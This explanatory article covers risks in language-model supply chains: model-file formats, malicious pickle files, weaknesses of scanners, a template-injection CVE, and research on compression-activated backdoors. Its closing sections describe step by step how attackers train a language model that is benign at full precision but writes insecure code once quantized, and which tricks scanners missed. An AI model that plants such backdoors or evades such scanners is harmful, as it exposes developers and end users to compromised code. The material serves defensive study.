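# Risks from third-party components and model compression in language-model applications

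## What an application is built from and how models are made smaller

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply to answer customers, summarise documents, write code or operate other software. Its developers write only part of it. They take the model from one organisation, the software that runs it from another, and many smaller parts from companies and volunteers they may have no contact with. Each of these parts is a component, and engineers call the network of people who supply them a supply chain. Developers often run a compressed model, which takes up less memory than the original. Some compress it themselves, and others download a copy that someone else has compressed.

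Security specialists count models as part of the software supply chain. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the non-profit OWASP foundation's widely used list of risks, covers add-ons to models, file-conversion services and models that run on a user's own device, as well as outdated software packages. The list's 2026 edition also covers third-party models and model files, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

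### The parts of a support assistant

Suppose a company that sells printers gives its support staff an assistant that runs entirely on a laptop, so that customers' details stay on the machine. When a staff member types in a customer's question, the company's own code sends it to a small helper model, which turns it into a list of numbers. The code then finds the passages in the printer manuals whose lists of numbers are closest to the question's. The chat template, a short program shipped with the main model, combines the instructions, the question and the passages into one text and marks where each turn begins. The tokenizer splits that text into tokens (words and pieces of words, each with its own number). The inference engine runs the tokens through the main model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and produces a reply one token at a time. If the reply contains a request to look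 up an order, the code passes the request to a connected tool and returns the result to the model. A second helper model checks the finished text for unsafe content.

| Part | Its job in the assistant | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Moves text between the other parts | The printer company |
| Packages the code calls | Search documents, call the model, draw the chat window | Open-source projects and software companies, through a package registry |
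| Packages those packages need | Handle networking, file formats and arithmetic | Other projects, which the company may never have heard of |
| Inference engine | Loads the model and computes replies | An open-source project such as llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM |
| Model weights | Determine what the model writes | An AI company, often by way of a third party who compressed them |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Turn a conversation into the model's input | The model's maker, or whoever repackaged the model |
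| Adapter | Teaches the model the company's products and tone | The company itself, or an uploader on a model hub |
| Helper models | Find passages and screen replies | AI companies and research groups |
| Connected tools | Look up orders and deliveries | The maker of the order system, or a plug-in author |

The second and third rows together make up the application's dependencies. A developer chooses the direct ones, such as LangChain, which chains model calls together, or LiteLLM, which gives many models one common interface. The indirect ones are installed automatically. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort such tools into a data layer, a model layer and an application layer, and place quantization, the most common form of compression, in the model layer. As Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, an application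 that rents a model over the internet has fewer of these parts on its own machine, because the provider holds the weights, but it still needs much of the surrounding software.

Three of the rows, the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template, are usually distributed together. The GGUF format packs a whole model into one file, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation describes as containing tensors (the model's tables of weights) and metadata. The metadata hold the tokenizer settings and the chat template. Whoever makes the file therefore supplies all three, whether or not they trained the model, and can lose information in the process. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, examined 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and found that 26 lacked a field specifying how the engine should split text before tokenizing it. In one small coding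 model, the engine's fallback rule changed 6 to 8% of the tokens in a prompt. That model scored badly even uncompressed, but the missing field cannot be the whole explanation, because 14 of the 26 files worked.

An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights. The usual type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For example, one layer of a model might be a square table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 16.8 million numbers. Instead of retraining them all, the adapter's maker trains two narrow tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the engine running the model uses W + BA in place of W. The two tables hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original. An adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is quick to download, and engines such as vLLM can apply one to a model that is already running. Adding BA can still change every weight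 in the layer, so the small file size does not tightly limit how much an adapter can change the model's behaviour.

### Why developers shrink models

Models are made smaller mainly to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 14 GB, before the engine reserves any memory for the conversation. That would fill most of the memory in a 16 GB laptop. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model needs about 3.9 GB, which leaves space for the rest of the assistant.

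The saving also lets people run larger models. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists files for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, at 29.0 GB in an 8-bit format and 7.3 GB in a roughly 2-bit format.

Compression can also speed up text generation, because the engine has to read essentially all of an ordinary model's weights from memory to produce each new token. The guide to llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists generation speeds for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B of about 29 tokens per second at 16 bits and about 72 in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. Reading the prompt became slightly slower, falling from about 923 tokens per second to 822. During that stage, the engine processes many tokens in each pass over the weights, so it spends more time on arithmetic than on reading memory.

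### Quantization, with a block of four weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.80, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by 0.80, the largest absolute value, brings all four into the range from −1 to 1. Quantization then rounds each result to the nearest of seven evenly spaced values (−1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and multiplies it by 0.80 to restore the original scale.

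| Original weight | Divided by 0.80 | Nearest allowed value | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 |
| −0.31 | −0.39 | −1/3 | −0.27 |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The file stores a 3-bit code for each weight and one shared scale, 0.80. If the scale takes 16 bits, the block of four weights takes 28 bits instead of 64, or 7 bits per weight. Longer blocks share the scale among more weights, so a block of 32 weights needs 3.5 bits per weight.

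Two features of this arithmetic matter for the risks. First, a single large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole block. Without the 0.80, the largest weight would be −0.31, the steps would be much finer, and 0.12 would come back as 0.10 instead of 0. Second, many different original weights round to the same value. The second weight could have been anything between about −0.40 and −0.13 and would still have come back as −0.27. Two models that differ at full precision can therefore become identical after quantization, and attackers have learned to exploit this.

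Q4_K, the block type behind Q4_K_M, refines this method by dividing a superblock of 256 weights into eight groups of 32. *block_Q4_K*, a reference page from the software company Modular, gives the layout: 128 bytes of 4-bit codes, 12 bytes of scales and offsets for the groups, and 4 bytes for one overall scale and one overall offset. The total is 144 bytes, or exactly 4.5 bits per weight. A Q4_K_M file averages more, 4.89 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B, because it stores some layers in a more precise format.

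Choosing the scale also takes more work than in the example. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) wrote out the procedure in *Mind the Gap*. As far as they knew, it had previously existed only as source code. The tool starts with a simple scale and offset for each group. It then adjusts the scale slightly, rounds the weights again, solves for the scale and offset that best fit the rounded codes, and keeps whichever version gives the smallest weighted error. By default, the weighting depends on the weights themselves. The user can instead supply an importance matrix, a set of statistics that show which weights matter most to the model's output. These statistics are collected by running the model on a sample text. Choosing a sample text for this purpose is called calibration.

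### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes the weights judged least important or sets them to zero. The simplest measure of importance is a weight's size. Pruning half of the block above this way would leave 0.80, −0.31, 0 and 0, and the two remaining weights would keep their exact values instead of being rounded as in quantization. Other methods multiply each weight's size by the strength of the signal that usually passes through it, measured on sample text. Zeros stored at full width take up as much memory as other weights, so the gain comes from formats and chips that can skip zeros, or from removing whole layers. llama.cpp's quantization tool has an option to remove layers, so one command can both prune and quantize. Modular's *LLM quantization* handbook page describes a longer routine in which developers prune a trained model, train it a little more to repair the damage, and then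 quantize it.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The student has its own weights, so nobody can check it against the teacher weight by weight, as they could with a quantized copy. A distilled model can also involve several suppliers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Meta trained the underlying Llama model, and DeepSeek trained it further on text from its much larger R1 model. *PRISM* (2026), a study of quantized models, used GGUF files of this model supplied by a third-party uploader named bartowski. Only one of the seven models in that study came as GGUF files from its own maker.

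### The common formats and who applies them

Most quantized models that a developer meets use one of these formats:

- LLM.int8() stores weights in 8 bits and keeps a small share of the arithmetic at 16.
- NF4 uses 4 bits, with its sixteen allowed values crowded around zero, where most weights lie.
- GPTQ, usually at 4 bits, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those still to come so that they offset the error, with sample text as a guide.
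- AWQ, also usually at 4 bits, uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them before rounding.
- GGUF types run from about 2 to 8 bits. In Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, K the block scheme described above, and M (medium) the share of layers that get more bits.

LLM.int8() and NF4 follow a fixed rule that needs no search or sample text, so users can turn them on with one setting when they load a full-precision model. GPTQ, AWQ and the K types take more computation, and Egashira and colleagues observe that a third party commonly quantizes the model once and uploads the result for others to use.

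Becoming such a third party takes little skill. Researchers made thirteen builds of one model for *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) with llama.cpp's tool, changing only the format name in the command. A build is a compressed copy made with a particular method and set of options. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, also hosts a web page that converts a model without any installation. The tools have received little scrutiny. Huang and colleagues sorted the research on supply-chain risks published up to the end of 2024 and found 218 papers on data, models, prompts or code, and 8 on the toolchain, the category that includes conversion and quantization software.

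As a result, popular models circulate in many versions. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers, and the median was three. They then compared files that different publishers had made from the same model under the same format name. In 98.1% of 738 such groups, no two files were identical. Publishers had used different sample texts, or none, and had given the extra bits to different layers.

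So the label Q4_K_M does not determine the file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried to rebuild all 23 published types of one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from the information on its web page, and matched none. When they copied the list of layer formats from the published files, they matched all 23 bit for bit.

Whether such differences matter to a user depends on their cause. Liu and Tsai also compared two builds of another model that differed only in a compiler setting. Their scores on a standard measure of text prediction differed by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A different choice of calibration can have a much larger effect, as the failures in Ollama's library showed.

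### Three ways to inherit harm

The printer company's staff can suffer from a component in three ways, and each calls for its own kind of check.

One kind of weakness, and the most familiar, is an accidental flaw in software. For example, a programmer may forget to limit what a request can contain, and an outsider who discovers the mistake can read files or take over the machine. Such flaws are common enough that Wang and colleagues collected 529 of them from 75 projects. Public databases list known flaws, and the usual remedy is an updated version. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, which covers such a flaw even if no one ever attacks it.

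A second risk is a part that an attacker planted, such as a package with hidden code, an adapter trained to misbehave, or a chat template with added instructions. The person who distributes it may not know it is harmful. In an attack that Egashira and colleagues built, the attacker publishes a model that behaves well at full precision. A volunteer then quantizes it in good faith, and the harmful behaviour appears only in the quantized file. The quantization software works as its developers intended, so there is no programming error to find and no update that removes the problem.

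The third is an unplanned change in behaviour. For her census of the Ollama library, Patodiya ran each of the 305 files on 15 programming tasks and gave the files that failed a longer test of 164 tasks. Six files solved none of the 164, and a seventh solved at most six. All seven were models with 4 billion weights or fewer, compressed to roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. They produced text at normal speed without crashing or reporting an error, but the text was useless as code.

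Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven failed files from the original weights, without calibration, and every rebuilt file matched the published one tensor for tensor, so corruption did not cause those failures. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B she then changed only one thing, adding an importance matrix, and at three compression levels the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks out of 164. The smaller 1.5B version of that model still worked after the same uncalibrated compression, so a developer could not have predicted the failure from the recipe or the model's size and would have had to run the file to find it. The failure rate was low, at seven in 305, but the test covered only programming, where a wrong answer is easy to score. It would have missed a build that had become less accurate about printer repairs or more willing to help with a harmful request.

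Users often can't tell these cases apart from the output alone. An assistant that starts to write insecure code may contain a planted behaviour, or it may have lost precision in the wrong place. Even a specialist can get the cause wrong. The first version of Patodiya's study reported the failing Ollama files as defective conversions, because it had compared them with files made by a different recipe.

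## Up to 2025: model files that run code when loaded

Some model files run code on the computer that loads them, so an attacker who controls such a file can take over the machine before the model produces any output. The usual cause is pickle, Python's format for saving and restoring objects. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, uses pickle by default to save weights. The *Pickle Scanning* page in Hugging Face's hub documentation warns that attackers can use a pickle file to run any code on the computer that opens it.

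### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order as it reads the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the small virtual machine inside Python that does this. To rebuild a table of weights, it might go through these steps:

1. Fetch a function, by name, from a library on the user's computer.
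2. Collect the function's inputs, such as the place where the numbers are stored.
3. Call the function, which returns the finished table.
4. Attach the table to the model and go on to the next one.

Pickle is convenient because a programmer can save almost any object by naming the function that rebuilds it. But the format does not restrict which function the first step can name. An attacker can name one that passes a command to the operating system, and Python will call it with the same access to files and the network as the program loading the model. On the printer company's laptop, those files could include customers' details. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the staff might notice nothing. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011.

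### Models that bring their own code

Developers can also explicitly allow a model's repository to run code. Some models use designs that the standard libraries do not support, so their makers publish Python files with the weights. If a developer turns on the trust_remote_code option, Hugging Face's transformers library downloads these files and runs them with the developer's access rights.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.7%. Most of this code has an ordinary purpose, such as defining a new kind of layer. However, an attacker can copy a popular repository, change the code and present it as an improved version, or hijack the account of a trusted model maker. The researchers also read about 600 developer discussions and found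 that many users thought the option that allows custom code to run only let the library read a model's description.

The count of 36,697 repositories measures exposure, not attacks. Siddiq and colleagues searched the code for signs of malware, and most of the matches were harmless, such as markers of particular file types. They also ran several model scanners, which flagged nothing in the code that runs at loading, but these scanners mainly inspect model files rather than the Python files beside them. None of the five hubs in the study fully isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

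### Safetensors and restricted loading

Hugging Face's main answer to pickle was safetensors, a format that contains no instructions to carry out. A safetensors file stores the weights as plain numbers, labelled with each table's name, shape and number type. To load the file, a program only has to copy the numbers into memory. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). It also uses a conversion tool to offer model owners safetensors copies of their existing models. The GGUF format also restricts a file to fixed kinds of data.

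Pickle was still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these also offered safetensors, because owners often keep the old file after converting a model. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure covers repositories of all ages, so the two are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that makers of new models use pickle much less.

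Large language models have moved further than most toward safetensors, the format in which Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were released. But Kellas and colleagues found that people who train these models further sometimes upload an extra pickle file with their training settings. The rest of a repository can also be unsafe even when the weights are safe. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a model that comes with its own Python code.

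PyTorch's developers kept pickle and restricted what it can do. Their restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, rejects any file that uses a function outside a short allowed list. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% had at least one model it could not load. Some library authors have dealt with this by switching the protection off. The text-analysis library Flair does so inside its own loading function, so a developer who uses Flair can lose the protection without choosing to.

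PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. It also stopped all 84 malicious files, and refused 51 harmless ones instead of 95. Restricted loading can still fail. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed that an attacker can get past leading scanners and even PyTorch's restricted loader.

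### How scanners judge a file

Hugging Face scans every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV, the pickle scanner PickleScan and tools from outside security companies. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on the other four hubs they studied, although the maintainers of one, OpenMMLab, review each contribution themselves.

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions that the file would import against their own list. ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling a list of allowed ones, and PickleScan a combination of both.

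A list of forbidden functions is always incomplete. Python and the libraries used with models contain a huge number of functions, and some can run a command or open another file in normal use. An attacker needs only one that the scanner's developers left off the list. ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall test. Kellas and colleagues found that five of the nine used functions missing from its list, and three loaded another harmful file while running.

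A list of allowed functions avoids this problem but flags any harmless model that does something unusual. With either approach, a function's name often isn't enough to judge whether it is being used maliciously. Python's getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but the popular YOLO image-recognition models also need it. Hugging Face had marked 21 pickle files as unsafe in the recent repositories that Qin and colleagues examined. The researchers inspected all 21, most of which were YOLO models, and found nothing malicious. To reduce such false alarms, the security company JFrog supplies the hub with a scanner that analyses the code it finds, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page.

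Scanners can also fail to read the instructions at all. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the hub. PickleScan had missed them, probably because their maker had compressed them in an unexpected format. PickleScan also had trouble with damaged files because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python doesn't check first, so it can carry out a harmful instruction before it reaches the damaged part. Trail of Bits, the company behind Fickling, still judged in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) that people who download public models have little or no protection against malicious files.

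### How many malicious files there are

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) looked for malicious models by running them. Their tool, ModelShield, loads a model in a separate process, gives it a test input and records the model's requests to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 attack patterns, such as reading a password file and sending the contents to another computer.

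The researchers scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. They singled out two as real-world malware. One was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kB. Loading it opened a connection that let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The other looked like a LoRA adapter but sent information about the user's computer to outside servers. By 19 August, the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more cases of real-world malware.

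The true number is probably higher. Ali and Case also checked a subset of 10,000 models with four scanners that inspect files without running them. Together these flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight and missed three. The other 557 flags were false alarms.

### How well the scanners work

Kellas and colleagues assembled a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, which several teams have used. In the table, the results for PyTorch's loader come from Kellas and colleagues, and the others come from Ali and Case.

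| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and allowed functions | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and patterns of known flaws | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowed functions | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowed functions | 0 | 95 |
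| PickleBall | Allowed functions for each library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 37 | 0 |

Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 only did something harmless when run, such as printing a message, and one was not malicious. Others needed software missing from the test machine or worked only on Windows. An attacker could evade detection in a similar way with a file that does harm only under certain conditions. Fickling did badly partly because it could not read PyTorch's archives. When Qin and colleagues tested it on 1,051 files, it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could scan but flagged 99.5% of the harmless ones.

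A scanner can also look accurate because it gives no verdict on difficult files. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 groups of specially made files, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only 67 groups (49.6%). It could not finish analysing 48 of the malicious groups, so a company that treated "no result" as "safe" would have let them in. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged all 50 harmless groups it could judge. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary models, because many of the harmless test files used custom loading code that looks suspicious.

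DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, is designed to avoid both kinds of error by looking at how a file uses each function. It simulates the loading process without carrying out the risky steps, then uses a language model to judge whether the relevant steps are a normal part of rebuilding a model. On the researchers' own test set, it caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But the result depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92.

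### What a safe format does not settle

A data-only file can still be dangerous if other software runs part of it as code. In May 2024, the maintainers of llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-34359. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10.

The package read the chat template from a GGUF file and ran it with Jinja2, a widely used template engine, to build the model's prompt. Jinja2 templates can contain small calculations as well as fixed text. According to GitLab's advisory, the package ran them without a sandbox, a restricted environment isolated from the rest of the system. A malicious template could therefore run the attacker's code when the application prepared a prompt. The GGUF format itself had no instruction for running code, and a scanner that looked only for pickle would have found nothing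 wrong.

The maintainers fixed the flaw by running templates in a sandbox. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python* lists versions from 0.2.30 up to, but not including, 0.2.72 as vulnerable. Updating the package blocks this attack from any GGUF file. A sandboxed template can still change the model's input, and so affect its replies, without running any forbidden code.

A model's weights can also cause harm without running code. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop. If someone trains a model to write insecure code, its weights are still ordinary numbers. Safetensors will store them, PyTorch's restricted loader will accept them, and a malware scanner will correctly report that the file contains no malicious code. Hugging Face advises developers to use safetensors instead of pickle files in production, and also to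 take models only from sources they trust and test them before use.

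## 2021 to 2024: models built to turn harmful when quantized

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers learned to build models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Because of this form of compression-activated attack, a developer who tests a model before compressing it can still end up with a harmful one.

### How developers judged compression

In this period, developers mostly judged a quantized model by its loss of accuracy. In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues compared 8-bit models with their originals on four standard language tests and on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a model with 13 billion weights, perplexity was 12.45 both before and after compression, while a simpler 8-bit method raised it to 19.08. They concluded that their method caused no loss of performance. Their measurements supported this, but two models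 can get the same average score and still answer individual questions differently.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), by Hooker, Courville and colleagues, had already reported such differences in an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a class such as "canoe" or "paddle". Rounding the model's weights to 8-bit integers lowered its average accuracy only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but accuracy on 119 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly compared with the average. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the threshold the researchers used, so some of the shifts were real. Pruning 90% of the weights shifted 637 classes and lowered average accuracy by four percentage points.

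Nobody had planned these changes. In 2021, several research groups asked whether an attacker could choose what would change.

### Image classifiers that failed when rounded

In April 2021, Tian, Suya and colleagues described in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* how such an attack might reach its victims. An attacker publishes a model, and a model hub tests it at full size and finds nothing wrong. A developer trusts that test, compresses the model to fit a phone and checks only its accuracy. The compressed model contains a working backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can set off with a mark in the input called a trigger. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a small white square in one corner of the image.

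The researchers built such models for both quantization and pruning. In most settings, the trigger worked on more than 90% of images after compression. Two leading detection methods were unlikely to find the backdoor in the uncompressed model. The researchers advised developers to run security tests on the version of a model that they will use.

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, showed that an attacker could do more than plant a backdoor. They tried three aims: making the whole model useless, making it fail on one class or one chosen image, and adding a backdoor. For each aim, they trained the full-precision model to behave normally and, at the same time, trained its rounded copies to misbehave. To make the model useless, they minimised this sum:

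L(f(x), y) + λ Σᵢ (5 − L(Qᵢ(x), y))²

Here f is the full-precision model, Qᵢ is a copy of it rounded to i bits, and L measures the error on an image x whose correct class is y. The first part is small when the full-precision model is right. The second part is zero when every rounded copy has an error of 5, meaning it gives the correct class a probability below 1%. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts.

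The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Attacker's aim | What the researchers measured | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model useless | Accuracy on all images | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Make it fail on one class | Accuracy on that class | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Make it mislabel one chosen image | Success over ten attempts | 20% | 90% | 100% |
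| Add a backdoor | Images with the trigger put in the attacker's class | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. Ordinary rounding does not explain the collapse to that level, because a clean ResNet-18 kept its full accuracy of 93.6% at 8 bits and still reached 84.7% at 4 bits. Random noise does not explain it either. When Hong and colleagues added such noise to 40 copies of another network, quantizing the copies lowered their accuracy by at most about 13 percentage points.

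The attacks did not always work at 8 bits. In the VGG16 network, the backdoor's success rate was 29.3% at full precision, 30.8% at 8 bits and 96.2% at 4 bits. Rounding to fewer bits alters the weights more, which gives an attacker larger changes to exploit.

### Planting the harm first and hiding it second

Training both versions at once can be unreliable because the two goals can require conflicting changes to the same weights. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues tried this, and the results fluctuated severely during training. They got stable results by splitting the training into two stages.

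In the first stage, they trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, which works both before and after quantization. In the second, they retrained the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, but kept each weight within half a rounding step of its earlier value. This limit was meant to keep the quantized model and its backdoor unchanged while the retraining removed the backdoor from the full-precision model.

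Ma and colleagues tested three network designs on three image collections. At full precision, the trigger worked on at most about 1% of images. After quantization with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices, the trigger worked on 98.8% to 100%. The attack also worked with PyTorch Mobile. The researchers reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, who confirmed that adjusting the software could not prevent it, because the cause was rounding, not a programming error.

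The researchers also ran four backdoor detectors on their models. None identified the backdoor at full precision, where it was inactive. After quantization, two could detect it, although one of them still missed it in several models. The researchers then made a version of the backdoor whose trigger worked only on images from certain classes, and all four detectors missed it even after quantization. Testing the compressed model, as Tian and colleagues advised, therefore makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it.

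### Moving the attack to language models

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues adapted the two-stage method to language models. An attacker can target far more behaviours in a language model, because it can write code, recommend products or refuse to answer. Many people also download language models and quantize them at home.

The attacker in this study starts with a published model and has enough computing power to train it further. The attacker can read the quantization software's source code but cannot change it, and does not know which method a user will choose. The researchers therefore targeted three popular fixed-rule methods at once: LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, another 4-bit format whose values are spaced differently from NF4's.

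The attack has three steps:

1. Train the model to do the harmful thing, mixing in ordinary examples so that it remains useful. At this point it is harmful both at full precision and when quantized.
2. For each weight, calculate the range of values that would round to the same result.
3. Retrain the full-precision model to behave well, without letting any weight leave its range.

The attacker publishes the model from the last step. It behaves well at full precision, but its weights still round to those of the harmful quantized model.

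### How far each weight can move

The ranges come directly from the rounding rule. Let α₁, α₂, …, αₙ be the allowed values in increasing order, and let s be the block's scale, the largest absolute value in the block. A weight that rounds to αⱼ will continue to do so anywhere between these limits:

lower limit = s × (αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ) / 2

upper limit = s × (αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁) / 2

Each limit is halfway to the neighbouring allowed value. The lowest value has no neighbour below it, so its range starts at sα₁. Similarly, the range of the highest value ends at sαₙ.

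The earlier rounding example, a block of four weights with seven allowed values and a scale of 0.80, shows how far a weight can move without changing its rounded value. The weight 0.12 rounds to 0, and the neighbouring values are −1/3 and 1/3. It will therefore still round to 0 if it stays between 0.80 × (−1/6) and 0.80 × 1/6, or −0.133 and 0.133.

| Weight after step 1 | Allowed range | Possible weight after step 3 | Restored weight in both cases |
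|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Fixed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −0.31 | −0.400 to −0.133 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 0.12 | −0.133 to 0.133 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.133 to 0.133 | 0.13 | 0 |

The first and third columns describe two different blocks, and a full-precision model can behave differently depending on which one it contains. After quantization the two blocks are identical. A language model has billions of weights, so even small changes to them can add up to a large change in behaviour.

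The largest weight has to stay fixed because it sets the scale for the others. If it fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the threshold below which weights round to 0 would fall from 0.133 to 0.117. The weight 0.12 would then round to 1/3 and dequantize to 0.23, so the quantized block would no longer match the one the attacker had prepared.

The researchers used projected gradient descent to keep the other weights in range. After every training update, this method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. For example, if an update raised a weight from 0.12 to 0.15, the method would lower it to 0.133.

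Ma and colleagues had let each weight move up to half a rounding step in either direction from its earlier value. A weight can stay within this limit and still round to a different number. If weights round to whole numbers, for example, 10.4 rounds to 10, but adding half a step gives 10.9, which rounds to 11. Ma and colleagues therefore also penalized changes to the quantized model during training. Egashira and colleagues used the exact range of values that round to the same number, so they could leave out this penalty, which would have made training about 30 times slower.

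Exact ranges also guarantee that if the user applies one of the targeted methods, the result will be exactly the harmful model from step 1, however much the full-precision model has improved. But the ranges may be too narrow for step 3 to succeed, and the researchers could only find that out by trying.

Targeting several methods makes step 3 harder, because each weight has to stay in the overlap of all its ranges. An 8-bit method has many more allowed values, so its ranges are much narrower. With the same scale of 0.80 and 255 evenly spaced values, the weight 0.12 could move only between about 0.117 and 0.123. These tighter limits made the repair less effective in StarCoder-1b, a code-writing model with about a billion weights. The repaired full-precision model wrote secure code 94.9% of the time when the researchers targeted only FP4, but 79.8% of the time when they targeted all three methods.

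### Insecure code

For their first test, Egashira and colleagues built models that wrote insecure code after quantization. They trained the models on four kinds of flaw in Python programs, which let an outsider inject commands into an operating system, inject commands into a database, access restricted files, or insert code into a web page. In step 1, the researchers rewarded insecure versions of a program over secure ones, and in step 3 they reversed the reward.

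They then had each model complete programs in which these flaws could occur, 100 times per test case, and checked the results with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding flaws in source code. The table gives the percentage of completions without a flaw.

| Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
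| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 |

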